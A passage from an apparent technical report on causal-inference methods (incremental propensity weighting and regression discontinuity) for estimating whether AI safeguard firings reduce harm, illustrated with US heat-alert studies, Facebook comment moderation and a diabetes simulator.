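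How much this overstates the variance depends on the outcome. For rare harms, the dropped term is tiny. For a daily count with mean 10 and variance 10, the first term is 110 when δ = 1, so the interval is more than three times as wide as it should be. Bojinov and Shephard suggest improving precision by subtracting a forecast of the outcome that uses only information from before the window. The same approach works here because the combined weights average 1, so we can replace M_tY_t with the forecast plus M_t times the forecast error.

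The variance bound can be too low when t₀ is 1 or more. Its proof treats errors at different times as uncorrelated, but neighbouring windows share decisions, so one unusual firing can shift several terms in the same direction. In the extreme case where every request is borderline and the outcome always occurs, setting δ = 3 and t₀ = 2 makes the true variance about 1.5 times the bound. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the truth only about 89% of the time. The problem is negligible for rare harms that don't cluster. For other outcomes, the analyst should also estimate the covariances between overlapping windows.

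### The cost of a longer window

Each weight can be as large as δ, so the combined weight can be as large as δ^(t₀ + 1). With δ = 3 and three decisions, that is 27. The following table assumes that every request is borderline and that earlier firings don't change the propensity of 0.30. The effective sample size, as a share of the actual one, shows how much information remains.

| Decisions in the window | t₀ | Largest possible weight, δ = 3 | Effective sample size, δ = 3 | Effective sample size, "always fire" |
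|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 75% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 57% | 9% |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 43% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 243 | 24% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 9 | 59,049 | 5.9% | 0.0006% |

Estimates of the effect of multiplying the odds of firing become less precise as the window grows, but estimates for a policy of always firing lose precision much faster. *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (Kim, Kennedy and Naimi, 2019) proves a general version of this result. The odds multiplier's advantage in precision grows almost exponentially with the number of decisions.

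Errors in the propensities also multiply. If each weight is 5% too large, the combined weight is 16% too large after three decisions and 63% too large after ten.

### A simulation with almost no overlap

Wu and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated series in which treatment was nearly predictable. In each period, the probability of treatment depended on five random features and on whether treatment had occurred in the previous period. The median probability of treatment was 99.3% after an untreated period and 0.7% after a treated one. Treatment raised the current outcome by 3 and the next one by 1.

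They generated 500 series for each setting and averaged the errors over 50 values of δ between 0.1 and 10. These are the results when they estimated the propensities with Super Learner, which combines several machine-learning and regression models:

| Length of series | t₀ | Bias | Root-mean-square error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.108 | 0.133 | 99.6% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.224 | 0.246 | 95.5% |
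| 200 | 9 | 0.411 | 0.430 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.034 | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.049 | 99.4% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 100.0% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 100.0% |
| 5,000 | 9 | 0.033 | 0.042 | 99.2% |

The average outcome without any intervention is 2.0, so a bias of 0.411 in the shortest series is about a fifth of that average. With 1,000 points or more, the errors are small even for the longest window. Coverage near 100% means the intervals are wider than necessary, as we'd expect from an upper bound. Logistic regression had the correct form but still did worse than Super Learner. For example, its bias was 0.557 with 200 points and t₀ = 9.

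These results are encouraging about extreme propensities, but a safeguard's log is harder to estimate from because firings and harms are both rare. Treatment occurred in about half of the simulated periods, whereas the safeguard in the running example fires on one request in 400. The simulations also used a continuous outcome rather than a rare harm. A series of 1,000 requests from an ordinary account might contain no firings and no harms, and the estimate would then be zero with an interval of zero width.

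### One long series, many conversations or many accounts

The appropriate method depends on what the log contains many independent copies of.

**One long series** might be a single large customer's requests, or a daily record of firings and incidents across a whole platform. There is no independent series to compare it with, so a precise estimate requires a long series. Wu and colleagues first define their estimator for one such series, using the framework of Bojinov and Shephard. Bojinov and Shephard assumed that the experimenter knew the probability of each treatment, and *Econometric analysis of potential outcomes time series* later extended their framework to non-experimental data.

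Bojinov and Shephard also offer an exact test of whether firings affect outcomes at all, which a developer can use if it has logged the firing probabilities. If firings have no effect, the outcomes would have been the same under any sequence of decisions. The analyst can therefore redraw the decisions many times from the logged probabilities, recalculate the estimate each time, and check whether the real estimate is unusual among the recalculated ones. This test needs no bound on the variance.

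Papadogeorgou and colleagues adapted the approach to observational data on US airstrikes and insurgent attacks in Iraq, a single series of 469 days. Their basic estimator had extreme weights over long windows. Dividing by the sum of the weights, instead of by the number of periods, helped considerably. They also found that the estimated upper bound on the variance could be too low when uncertainty was high. An alternative to weighting is to match similar stretches of the series. Mabene, Mock and colleagues (2026) matched hot summer periods with warm ones in *Estimating excess mortality during heat waves using a causal inference framework*. A developer could similarly compare weeks with many firings to weeks with few, provided the traffic was otherwise alike.

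If the logs contain many short conversations from different users, we can treat each conversation as an independent case and apply the intervention to all its decisions. A fixed window would waste data because, with t₀ = 2, a conversation of three requests provides only one usable outcome. We can calculate an ordinary standard error from the variation between conversations, so we don't need an upper bound. Kennedy's original method works this way, and its influence-function estimator extends to repeated decisions.

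Kim and colleagues add a correction for people who drop out of a study, dividing each weight by the estimated probability that the person stays. This estimates what would have happened if nobody had left, assuming that the recorded history explains why people leave. The correction makes sense if the developer merely loses track of some users. But if a refusal makes a user abandon the conversation, leaving is an effect of the safeguard, and the developer should count it as an outcome.

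**Many accounts with long histories.** Wu and colleagues had similarly structured data, with daily records over 11 warm seasons from each of 2,837 US counties. They estimated the effect in each county separately, then combined the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This assumes that treatment in one county doesn't affect outcomes in another. For a safeguard, the corresponding assumption about users fails if a flag on one user can suspend a whole organization. In that case, the unit of analysis should be the organization.

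Their way of combining estimates is also poorly suited to rare harms. Most accounts would have no recorded harm, so their estimated variance would be zero and they would receive the largest possible weight. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that precision weights produce an average for a hypothetical population. A developer who wants the total harm averted can instead add up (1 − M_t) × Y_t within each account, then add the account totals. The variation between accounts gives the standard error and already allows for overlapping windows.

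### Sequences of text

A conversation's history consists mostly of text, which is difficult to reduce to a few variables. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* applies the odds multiplier to sequences of sentences or other segments. The treatment is whether a segment contains a particular feature. To adjust for the rest of the text, the method runs each segment through an open language model and trains a neural network to reduce the model's internal numerical representation to the few dimensions that matter for the outcome.

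In simulations with 2,000 to 5,000 texts of up to ten segments, the 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The paper also reanalyses an experiment in which 2,085 people read two-sentence arguments about the Hong Kong protests. Changing the odds that the first sentence mentioned a US commitment to Hong Kong noticeably changed average support for the protesters. The same change to the second sentence had much less effect.

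The equivalent question for a safeguard is whether a refusal does more damage early in a conversation than later. People in the experiment read randomly assigned texts and answered one question at the end, whereas users choose what to write and respond to each answer as they go. Traits that don't appear in the text, such as an account's trust level, could therefore confound the result. The method also requires that the treatment can change without altering the other relevant features of the same segment. A refusal replaces the entire answer, so an analyst would have to adjust for the user's request and the earlier conversation, but not for the wording of the answer.

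### Choosing t₀ for a safeguard

Wu and colleagues recommend the shortest window that still captures the carryover. The choice of window can change the conclusion, as it did in their study of heat alerts. In the Iraq study, an increase in airstrikes was followed by fewer attacks in Baghdad three days later but more attacks after a week. A developer who looked only at the first few requests after a firing could miss users who return later with a better disguised version of the same request.

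The choice of window is best based first on how the product works. If a fallback lasts for the rest of a conversation, the window should cover the conversation. If flags lead to additional checks on an account, the window should cover the period in which old flags still count. The developer knows these rules, but outside researchers may not. It is harder to know how long users remember a refusal, and no practical window will capture habits that change over months.

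A window that covers many requests may reduce precision less than the earlier table suggests. When the propensity is exactly 0 or 1, the weight is 1, so only uncertain decisions reduce precision. In the running example, 98% of requests are ordinary, so a window of 50 requests would contain one uncertain decision on average. Fallbacks that last for the rest of the conversation also limit the loss of precision, because the safeguard stops running after its first firing. In the conversations with three borderline requests, this keeps the combined weight from exceeding 1.875. Three firings in a row would otherwise have a weight of 6.6.

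To benefit from this, the analyst has to set the propensity to exactly 0 wherever the safeguard could not have fired. If a model estimates 0.001 instead, the combined weight over 50 such requests falls by about 10% at δ = 3. The method can't measure carryover under a fixed cutoff because every weight is then 1.

Before looking at the outcomes, the developer should calculate the effective sample size for several window lengths, using only windows that contain a firing. If the effective sample size is too small at the length needed to cover known carryover, lowering δ is usually better than shortening the window. For example, lowering δ from 3 to 1.5 reduces the largest possible weight over five uncertain decisions from 243 to about 7.6.

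The developer should then choose one main window and also report estimates for a few shorter and longer ones. If the estimate changes steadily as t₀ increases, the main window may be too short, although growing errors in the weights can cause the same pattern. If the estimate levels off, longer windows probably add little except noise. However, even if it levels off at five decisions, an effect could still appear after fifty.

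## A complete application: heat alerts in the United States

Wu and colleagues used the odds multiplier and daily records to estimate how many deaths and hospital admissions the United States would have avoided if the National Weather Service had issued heat alerts more readily. Most of their analysis is a good model for a developer with a safeguard log, but some of the results are too large to believe.

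### Data and model

The study covers 2,837 counties from April to October of each year from 2006 to 2016, which is 2,354 days per county and about 6.7 million county-days in total. An alert is either a heat advisory or the more serious excessive heat warning. Alerts covered 2.52% of county-days. Weinberger, Wu and colleagues (2021) counted 168,604 alert days over the same period in *Heat warnings, mortality, and hospital admissions among older adults*. The median county had 44 alert days in the 11 years, and at least one county had only one.

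The outcome data come from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers nearly all Americans aged 65 and over. Wu and colleagues counted deaths from all causes, because they had no data on cause of death. They also counted hospital admissions for five conditions that earlier research had linked to extreme heat: heat stroke, urinary tract infections, septicemia, renal failure, and fluid and electrolyte disorders. The records contain about 10.5 million deaths, or 1.57 per county per day.

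The propensity model estimates the probability of an alert on each day from:

- the heat index (a measure of how hot it feels, given the humidity) on that day and the two days before, and its average so far that season
- whether there was an alert on each of the two previous days, and the number of alerts so far that season
- the average number of deaths or admissions so far that season
- the day of the week and federal holidays.

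Wu and colleagues fitted this model with Super Learner, the combination of methods from their simulations. They kept the list of features short because a longer one would have made the estimates unstable. The heat index in the data describes the weather that occurred, but forecasters issue alerts based on a forecast. Some confounding is therefore possible, because an alarming forecast can lead to an alert and also cause people to stay indoors.

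The main analysis uses t₀ = 2, so it changes the odds of an alert on the day itself and the two days before. It produces a curve of outcomes against δ for each county, then averages the curves. County i is weighted in proportion to 1/(V_i + Δ²), where V_i is the variance of that county's estimate and Δ² is the variance of the true effects between counties. If Δ² is large, all counties get almost equal weight, whatever their population. The model also allows neighbouring counties to have similar effects.

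### What δ = 10 means

In Los Angeles County, multiplying each day's odds of an alert by 10 would have raised the number of alerts from 56 to 128, or from about 5 a year to 12. A day with a 90% chance of an alert would have had a 98.9% chance, and a day with a 1% chance would have had about a 9% chance.

If every day had started with the same chance of an alert, δ = 10 would have produced about 461 alerts. The actual figure is much lower because most days start with almost no chance of an alert. The stricter policy is therefore fairly modest, with alerts on 5.4% of days instead of 2.4%.

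### The results

The estimates changed between two versions of the paper. These are the deaths averted at δ = 10, with 95% intervals:

| | February 2022 preprint | August 2022 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Per county per day, three-day window | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17) | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.32) |
| Per county per day, six-day window | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.24) | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.24) |
| Hottest 5% of days in one season, all counties | 2,329 (−510 to 5,168) | 4,653 (−415 to 9,576) |

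The August version introduced the spatial model for neighbouring counties, which is also in the code that Wu and colleagues released with the 2023 *Biostatistics* article. The estimate for deaths roughly doubled between versions, while the estimates for hospital admissions fell by about three quarters. The August preprint plots the curve for deaths on an axis marked only from −0.1 to 0.1, which is too narrow to show an interval that reaches 0.32.

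In the main analysis, the intervals for deaths and for all five kinds of admission include zero. Wu and colleagues call this weak evidence of a benefit. They got similar curves from the 550 counties with more than 100,000 people, and again no result was significant. The effects differed greatly between counties. Separate analyses of Maricopa, Santa Clara and New York found significant reductions in deaths, but these three counties were selected, so their results are little evidence about the other 2,834.

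The six-day result is the only significant national estimate that Wu and colleagues report. Its p-value is about 0.001, so it remains significant after a standard correction for testing 18 national curves (three window lengths for each of six outcomes). We should still be cautious about it because it didn't change between versions, even though the main estimate doubled. Wu and colleagues may not have recalculated it with the new pooling method. An error in the weights could also have produced it, as we'll see below.

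### From a daily average to a national total

The estimate of 0.15 is an average over all 214 days of the warm season, but the total of 4,653 deaths covers only the hottest 5% of days, or 10.7 days a year. The total is the unrounded average, 0.153, multiplied by 2,837 counties and 10.7 days. The February total of 2,329 comes from the same calculation with an average of 0.077.

This calculation assumes that the stricter policy averts as many deaths on a very hot day as on an average warm-season day. That assumption can't hold for the odds multiplier, which changes almost nothing on cool days, so nearly all the averted deaths should fall on hot days. If 0.153 is the true average over the whole season, the national total should be 20 times as large, at about 93,000 deaths a year. If all of those fell on the hottest 5% of days, the policy would avert about 3.1 deaths per county on each of those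 days, twice the number that occur on an average day.

A total of 93,000 is also far more than the number of people who die from heat. *Estimating the number of excess deaths attributable to heat* (2020) estimates 5,608 such deaths a year in 297 counties with 62% of the US population, which scales up to roughly 9,000 for the whole country. Mabene and colleagues estimate that hot periods in Los Angeles cause 8.5 more deaths over three days than warm ones. If each of the 72 extra alerts had prevented all 8.5, the average would still be only 0.26 deaths prevented per day in the most populous county in the country.

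The published total of 4,653 looks more plausible than 93,000, but only because the calculation leaves out 95% of the days in the average.

### A tenth of everything

The estimates for hospital admissions may show what went wrong. The table compares the number of events averted, as estimated in the August preprint, with the number we would expect on 5% of days in an average season. The last column shows how much more common each outcome was on hot days than on days at least 5°F cooler, according to Weinberger and colleagues.

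| Outcome | Expected on 5% of days | Estimated averted, δ = 10 | Share averted | Increase on hot days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 47,578 | 4,653 | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Heat stroke | 443 | 42 | 9.5% | 44.6% |
| Urinary tract infections | 6,473 | 634 | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Septicemia | 11,886 | 1,157 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Renal failure | 5,490 | 585 | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 4,219 | 405 | 9.6% | 8.1% |

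Every outcome falls by about a tenth. If alerts protected people from heat, they should prevent a much larger share of heat stroke than of septicemia, and they could hardly prevent 10% of deaths when heat raises deaths by about 1%. (The last column leaves out many of the very hottest days, when the increases may be larger.)

Weights that are slightly too small would explain this pattern. The combined weights should average 1. If they average 0.9 instead, every estimated outcome falls by a tenth, whether or not alerts have any effect. At δ = 10, a day without an alert has a weight of 1/(1 + 9π). If the true probability of an alert on cool days is zero but the model estimates 0.4%, each day's weight is 0.965 instead of 1, and the product over three days is 0.90.

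An ordinary calibration check could miss this error. The model might overestimate the probability of an alert on cool days and underestimate it on hot ones, yet still predict the right total number of alerts. These errors would not cancel in the weights, because at δ = 10 a weight is over five times as sensitive to an error near π = 0 as to the same error at π = 0.5.

This kind of error also grows as the window gets longer. In the February preprint, the three-day estimate is 4.9% of average deaths and the six-day estimate is 9.6%. Weights that were 1.7% too small each day would produce both figures. Real delayed effects could also make the estimate grow. Only checking the average weights could distinguish the two explanations, and the six-day result deserves little confidence until someone does.

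A developer can run this check in a few minutes by replacing the outcome with 1 in every row of the log. The estimate should then be 1 at every δ, apart from chance variation. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as Papadogeorgou and colleagues did, removes this error but not other errors in the propensities.

### Other studies of heat alerts

Weinberger and colleagues tried to match each alert day with a non-alert day in the same county and month whose heat index was within 2°F. Deaths were 0.5% higher on the alert days, with an interval from 0.3% lower to 1.3% higher. Admissions were 9.4% higher for heat stroke and 4.0% higher for fluid and electrolyte disorders, possibly because alerts prompt people to seek care. The researchers found matches for only 54.6% of alert days. Those days had an average heat index of 101°F, compared with 106°F for the unmatched ones. We can therefore learn little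 from the results about the hottest days, but they are relevant to extra alerts on milder ones.

This study estimates the effect of existing alerts, whereas Wu and colleagues estimate the effect of issuing more. That difference does not explain the gap between the results. If an alert lowers deaths by at most 0.3% on the day of the alert, adding alerts on another 3% of days would lower the season's deaths by at most about 0.01%, unless most of the benefit comes after that day.

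*Evaluations of heat action plans* describes a study of 20 US cities that used forecasting errors for another comparison. It looked at days just below the alert threshold when a wrong forecast led to an alert, and days just above it when a wrong forecast prevented one. The study found no overall reduction in deaths, although Philadelphia was an exception. The Korean study that used forecasting errors also found no clear reduction in total deaths.

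New York City's change in 2008 is closer to a developer lowering a cutoff. The city had activated its emergency plan at a forecast heat index of 105°F, and it lowered the threshold to 100°F, or 95°F for two days in a row. *Quantifying the impact of changing the threshold* (Benmarhnia, 2019) compared hot days with other days, before and after the change. Hospital admissions for heat illness among older people fell by 0.80 per hot day (0.27 to 1.33) relative to the trend on other days, or by about 50 over two summers. It found no significant effect when a made-up date or a made-up threshold replaced the real one.

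The estimate of 0.80 includes days above 105°F, when the city would have activated its plan anyway. On days below 105°F, the ones the new threshold affected, the reduction was 0.29 (0.06 to 0.52). This is still evidence of a benefit, but New York's plan also opens cooling centres and sends people to check on those at risk, so the estimate isn't the effect of a warning alone.

*Heat alerts and emergency department utilization* (2026) studied 443,106 adult visits to two emergency departments in San Diego County. Visits for heat-related conditions were 22% higher on days with an advisory and 36% higher on days with a warning, after adjustment for temperature and season. The study can't determine whether this is because alerts encourage people to get help or because alerts contain information about dangerous weather that the temperature records miss, and either may be true.

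*Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning* (Considine, Nethery and colleagues, 2025) examines which days should get alerts. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest reward, here the greatest benefit to health. It could show that choosing days better helps even if issuing more alerts overall does not.

These studies measure different things, so we can't average or rank their numbers. They cover extra alerts on any day, existing alerts on moderately hot days, and a lower threshold combined with other services. They also measure different outcomes. Unlike a rise in deaths, a rise in emergency visits may be a success if those visits prevent deaths.

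### What carries over to an AI safeguard

Heat alerts and safeguard firings are both rare and fall mostly on extreme cases. The features in the propensity model also have clear counterparts. The heat index corresponds to the classifier's score, the previous days' weather to earlier requests, the season's alerts to past flags on the account, and a county to an account or organization. In 2017, the Weather Service made a change similar to retraining a classifier when it switched its San Diego alerts from temperature thresholds to an index that also accounts for how unusual the heat is and how long it lasts.

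The first important difference is that people decide when to issue heat advisories, whereas a classifier with a fixed cutoff fires whenever a score reaches the cutoff. Between 2012 and 2016, about 65% of the advisories in coastal San Diego covered days that did not reach the official threshold, and 29% of the days that did reach it had no advisory. Forecasting errors and human judgment both contribute to this mismatch.

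The second difference is that the outcome is known for every day, because Medicare records deaths whether or not there was an alert. A developer rarely learns whether someone misused an answer, and may investigate flagged users more closely than others, which alone could make harm appear more common after the safeguard fires.

A heat alert also can't change tomorrow's temperature, so the most important feature in the propensity model doesn't depend on past alerts. But AI users often reword a request after a refusal, and an attacker who does so may learn where the cutoff is. The propensity model for a safeguard therefore depends much more on an accurate history, and results from last year's users may not hold once attackers have adapted.

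A heat alert also works only if people act on it, so a study may find no benefit because people ignored the advice. Blocking an answer doesn't require the user's cooperation, although the user may find the same material elsewhere. Blocking also immediately disrupts legitimate users' work. Wu and colleagues estimated only the benefits of more alerts, which is reasonable for a warning with few downsides, but a developer would have to run the same analysis on abandoned tasks as well as on harm.

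## When the safeguard is a fixed cutoff

Reweighting the log can't help when a classifier has a fixed cutoff, because every firing probability is 0 or 1. Regression discontinuity instead compares requests that score just above the cutoff with requests that score just below it. If the cutoff is 0.80, two questions about network scanners that score 0.801 and 0.799 are probably much alike, but the safeguard fires on only one. If the rate of harm changes abruptly at 0.80, the firing is the most likely reason.

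### The jump at the cutoff

Let s be the score and c the cutoff, and let μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) be the average outcomes with and without a firing, as before. The log shows μ₁ only above the cutoff and μ₀ only below it, but we can follow both curves up to the cutoff itself and subtract:

τ = μ₁(c) − μ₀(c)

This is the average effect of a firing on requests that score exactly c. The main assumption is continuity, which means that neither curve itself jumps at c. Attackers can be more common among high scorers than low scorers, and the analyst doesn't need to know who they are, as long as their share doesn't change suddenly at 0.80. The method therefore doesn't need to assume there is no unobserved confounding.

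Comparing the two groups' average outcomes would be too crude, because riskier requests score higher even within a narrow range. Analysts usually choose a window around the cutoff, fit a straight line to the outcomes on each side, and measure the gap between the lines at c. A wider window contains more data, but the true curves are less likely to be straight across it. Software can choose the window that minimizes the expected squared error. This leaves a little bias, so ordinary 95% intervals are slightly too narrow. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (Ghosh and Wager, 2025) describes a simple remedy, multiplying the standard error by 2.18 instead of 1.96.

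Suppose a safeguard has a cutoff of 0.80 and its log contains 400 requests for every 0.01 of score. Harm follows 10% of the requests just below the cutoff and 6% of those just above it, a jump of −0.04. With a window of 0.05 on each side, the analysis uses 4,000 requests and the standard error is about 0.017. The 95% interval runs from −0.077 to −0.003, so even a large effect is hard to measure with this much data.

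### Checking the continuity condition

Continuity fails if anything besides whether the safeguard fires also changes at the cutoff. A second safeguard might use the same score and cutoff. The developer might investigate every blocked request but only a sample of the others, so recorded harm would jump at the cutoff even if actual harm didn't. Users might also reword a request until it passes, which would make the requests on either side of the cutoff different.

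No test can prove continuity, but several can expose a failure:

- **Count the requests.** The number of requests at each score should not jump at the cutoff. A pile of requests just below it suggests that users are steering around the safeguard.
- **Look at the past.** Account age, earlier flags and anything else that was settled before the decision should not jump either.
- **Change the window.** The estimate should not depend heavily on the width the analyst chose.

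The scores also have to be finely graded. If a classifier reports only "low", "medium" or "high", no request is close to the cutoff. Retraining changes what a score means, so each version of the classifier needs its own analysis.

### From the jump to a decision

An effect at exactly one score may sound too narrow to be useful, but it's what a developer needs to decide on a small change. Let f(s) be the density of requests at score s. The average outcome under cutoff c is

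V(c) = ∫ μ₁(s) f(s) ds over scores above c + ∫ μ₀(s) f(s) ds over scores below c

and the share of requests on which the safeguard fires is

P(c) = ∫ f(s) ds over scores above c

Moving c changes only where the integrals begin and end, so the derivatives are

dV/dc = −(μ₁(c) − μ₀(c)) f(c)  and  dP/dc = −f(c)

Dividing the first by the second cancels the density and leaves μ₁(c) − μ₀(c), which is τ. The jump is therefore the marginal policy effect, meaning the change in outcomes per additional firing. Ghosh and Wager's proof requires that some requests score near c and that moving the cutoff doesn't change which requests people send.

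In the example, lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.79 adds 400 firings and prevents about 400 × 0.04 = 16 harms, or one for every 25 added firings.

Let λ be how bad one firing is, measured in the same units as the harm. The developer should therefore lower the cutoff slightly if the gain per firing exceeds λ, and raise it slightly if the gain is smaller. For example, a developer willing to accept up to 50 firings to avert one harm has λ = 0.02 and should lower the cutoff, while one willing to accept only 20 has λ = 0.05 and should raise it.

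The same log can help estimate λ. If the outcome is abandoned tasks, the jump shows how many users give up because the safeguard fires at the cutoff. The developer still has to decide how many abandoned tasks are as bad as one harm.

### Facebook's two cutoffs

The largest published application to an automated safeguard is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, by researchers at Meta and the Swiss university EPFL. They studied a classifier that scores Facebook comments for violence and incitement. Above one cutoff, Facebook hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Above a second, higher cutoff, it deletes the comment and warns the commenter. It also blocks repeat offenders from posting for a day.

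The data cover 412 million public comments in English by 1.3 million US adults from June to August 2022. For each thread, the researchers found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff, then counted the later comments in the thread and the later interventions, meaning comments that Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for each user, except that the count of later comments also included posts.

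User reports could lead to the deletion of comments that scored below a cutoff, and other systems exempted some that scored above it. Because the score alone did not determine whether a comment was deleted, the researchers used a "fuzzy" design, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of an intervention. For example, if the chance of deletion rose from 10% to 60% at the cutoff and later rule-breaking fell by 0.06, the estimated effect of a deletion would be −0.12. This estimate applies only to comments whose treatment depended on which side of the cutoff they fell.

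| Group | Outcome | Effect of deleting (95% interval) | Effect of hiding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Later comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | 0.7 (−1.9 to 3.4) |
| | Later interventions | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | Later comments | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.6 (−1.4 to 0.3) |
| | Later interventions | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
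| First-time offenders, 28 days | Later comments | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.4 (−6.1 to 5.4) |
| | Later interventions | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | Later comments | −9.8 (−42.0 to 22.3) | 3.9 (−6.4 to 14.2) |
| | Later interventions | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.11) |

Short threads just below the deletion cutoff went on to have about 28 further comments and 1.5 interventions. Deletion roughly halved the number of further comments and cut interventions by more than half (0.95). The reduction was still 0.88 when the researchers excluded the original commenter, so other people also behaved better. In longer threads, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

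First-time offenders just below the cutoff averaged 13 comments and 0.23 interventions in the following week. Deletion reduced comments by about a third and interventions by half. The researchers conclude that deletion discouraged users from breaking the rules for longer than it discouraged them from commenting. The evidence for a lasting effect on rule-breaking is good. It is less certain that the effect on commenting faded sooner, because the interval for comments over 28 days is wide enough to include a larger drop than the one in the first week. Interventions are also an imperfect measure of rule-breaking, since users who learned to evade the classifier would appear to have reformed.

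Human moderation has given similar results. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan et al., 2019) found that when moderators of a Reddit debating forum removed a comment, its author broke fewer rules soon afterwards.

Hiding had no significant effect on any outcome, in samples several times larger. One reason may be that hiding begins at a lower score, where comments are milder. Another may be that a deletion comes with a warning. Hiding can still be useful because it keeps people from seeing the comment.

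Facebook had already hidden most comments just below the deletion cutoff, so the deletion estimates compare deleting with hiding, not with doing nothing. Similarly, if an AI developer reroutes requests above one score and blocks them above a higher one, the jump at the higher cutoff would show the effect of blocking a request instead of rerouting it.

The study passed the usual checks. The number of comments didn't jump at either cutoff, and small changes to the window made little difference to the results. The researchers also repeated the analysis with outcomes from before each comment, which the intervention could not have affected. None of those 48 estimates was significant.

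### When the cutoff applies again and again

Most safeguards check the same user many times, and a firing can affect the score of the user's next request. Suppose a request scores 0.81, the safeguard fires, and the user rewords the request so that it scores 0.78 and passes. An analysis that treats each request separately would count the harm as prevented, even though it happened one request later.

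The developer must count later firings as well as later harms, because a firing changes the number of both. Suppose a firing at the cutoff prevents 0.04 harms on the current request, leads to 0.01 extra harms later, and causes an average of 0.25 more firings as the user tries again. In total, this prevents a net 0.03 harms over 1.25 firings, or 0.024 per firing. A developer with λ = 0.03 who relied on the single-request figure of 0.04 would wrongly lower the cutoff.

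A firing can also prevent later ones. In the Facebook study, deleting a first-time offender's comment led to about 0.19 fewer interventions over the next 28 days, so each extra deletion added only about 0.8 interventions in total.

Ghosh and Wager estimate the ratio directly. Their target is the change in total outcomes divided by the change in total treatments when the cutoff moves slightly for everyone, at every time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later events count. For a safeguard, the steps would be:

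1. For each request, add up the harms on that request and all later ones from the same account. Multiply a harm that occurs k requests later by γᵏ.
2. Add up the firings in the same way.
3. Fit a line on each side of the cutoff to the harm totals, and another pair to the firing totals. Give less weight to requests that are far from the cutoff or late in the account's history, and allow the average to differ between first requests, second requests and so on.
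4. Divide the jump in harms by the jump in firings, and calculate the standard error by account.

The method doesn't require the analyst to observe everything about the user, since the score alone determines whether the safeguard fires. But it assumes that accounts are independent and that each new score is somewhat unpredictable even given the account's history. A user who resends the same text to a deterministic classifier gets the same score, which violates the second assumption. A developer may have to treat such repeats as one request.

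Ghosh and Wager tested the method on an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. The simulated patients had a glucose reading every 30 minutes and received insulin before a meal if the reading was at least 150 mg/dL. The outcome was a risk index based on the next reading. An insulin dose changes later readings and therefore later doses, much as a refusal can change later requests. Each of the 1,000 simulations had 1,000 patients. The software has only ten distinct adults, so the researchers put them through many random scenarios.

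This table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true long-run effect, followed by their median width:

| Effective time horizon | Ghosh and Wager's method | Long-run totals, first reading only | Ordinary discontinuity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 94.8%, width 20 | 95.3%, width 23 | 0%, width 0.7 |
| 2 days | 95.6%, width 28 | 94.4%, width 54 | 0%, width 0.7 |
| No discounting | 95.4%, width 46 | 97.6%, width 119 | 0%, width 0.7 |

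The ordinary analysis's intervals never contained the right answer, because it precisely estimated insulin's immediate effect, which was close to zero, while the benefit accumulated over many readings. An analysis of long-run totals that used only each patient's first reading gave valid intervals, but they were up to 2.6 times as wide as the new method's.

Even the new method's intervals more than double in width as the horizon lengthens. Estimating from a safeguard's log would be harder still, because harms are much rarer than glucose readings. A developer might first use the method for a common outcome, such as abandoned tasks.

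### Lowering the cutoff further

The estimate of 16 harms averted assumes that a firing at a score of 0.79 prevents as much harm as one at 0.80. This is reasonable for scores this close together, but not for scores far apart, because requests with lower scores are usually less dangerous and so leave less harm for a firing to prevent.

Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, show that the log also contains evidence about how quickly the effect changes. The slope of the effect at the cutoff, τ′(c), is the slope of outcomes just above c minus the slope just below it. An ordinary discontinuity analysis already estimates both. The effect at a new cutoff is then approximately

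τ(c_new) ≈ τ(c) + (c_new − c) × τ′(c)

In the invented log, suppose the harm rate rises by 0.5 percentage points per 0.01 of score just below the cutoff, and by 0.3 points just above it. The benefit of a firing therefore shrinks by 0.2 points, or 0.002, for each 0.01 drop in score. At a score of 0.70, a firing would avert 0.02 harms instead of 0.04. Lowering the cutoff to 0.70 would add 4,000 firings that avert an average of 0.03 harms each, or about 120 harms in total, rather than the 160 we would get if the benefit stayed at 0.04. A developer with λ = 0.03 should stop lowering the cutoff at 0.75, where the benefit has fallen to 0.03.

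Dong and Lewbel apply the idea to a Massachusetts scholarship that waives tuition at public colleges for students above a test-score threshold. The scholarship led 7.6% of recipients at the threshold to choose a four-year public college over a private one. The effect fell quickly as scores rose, probably because stronger students had better private options. This decline suggests that a slightly lower threshold would reach students who respond more.

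To use the slope this way, we have to assume what Dong and Lewbel call local policy invariance, which means that a small change in the cutoff doesn't itself alter the effect of treatment at a given score. In one of their examples, a new threshold for summer school could change class sizes and so change how much students learn. A safeguard could violate the assumption if more refusals make users quicker to leave for another product.

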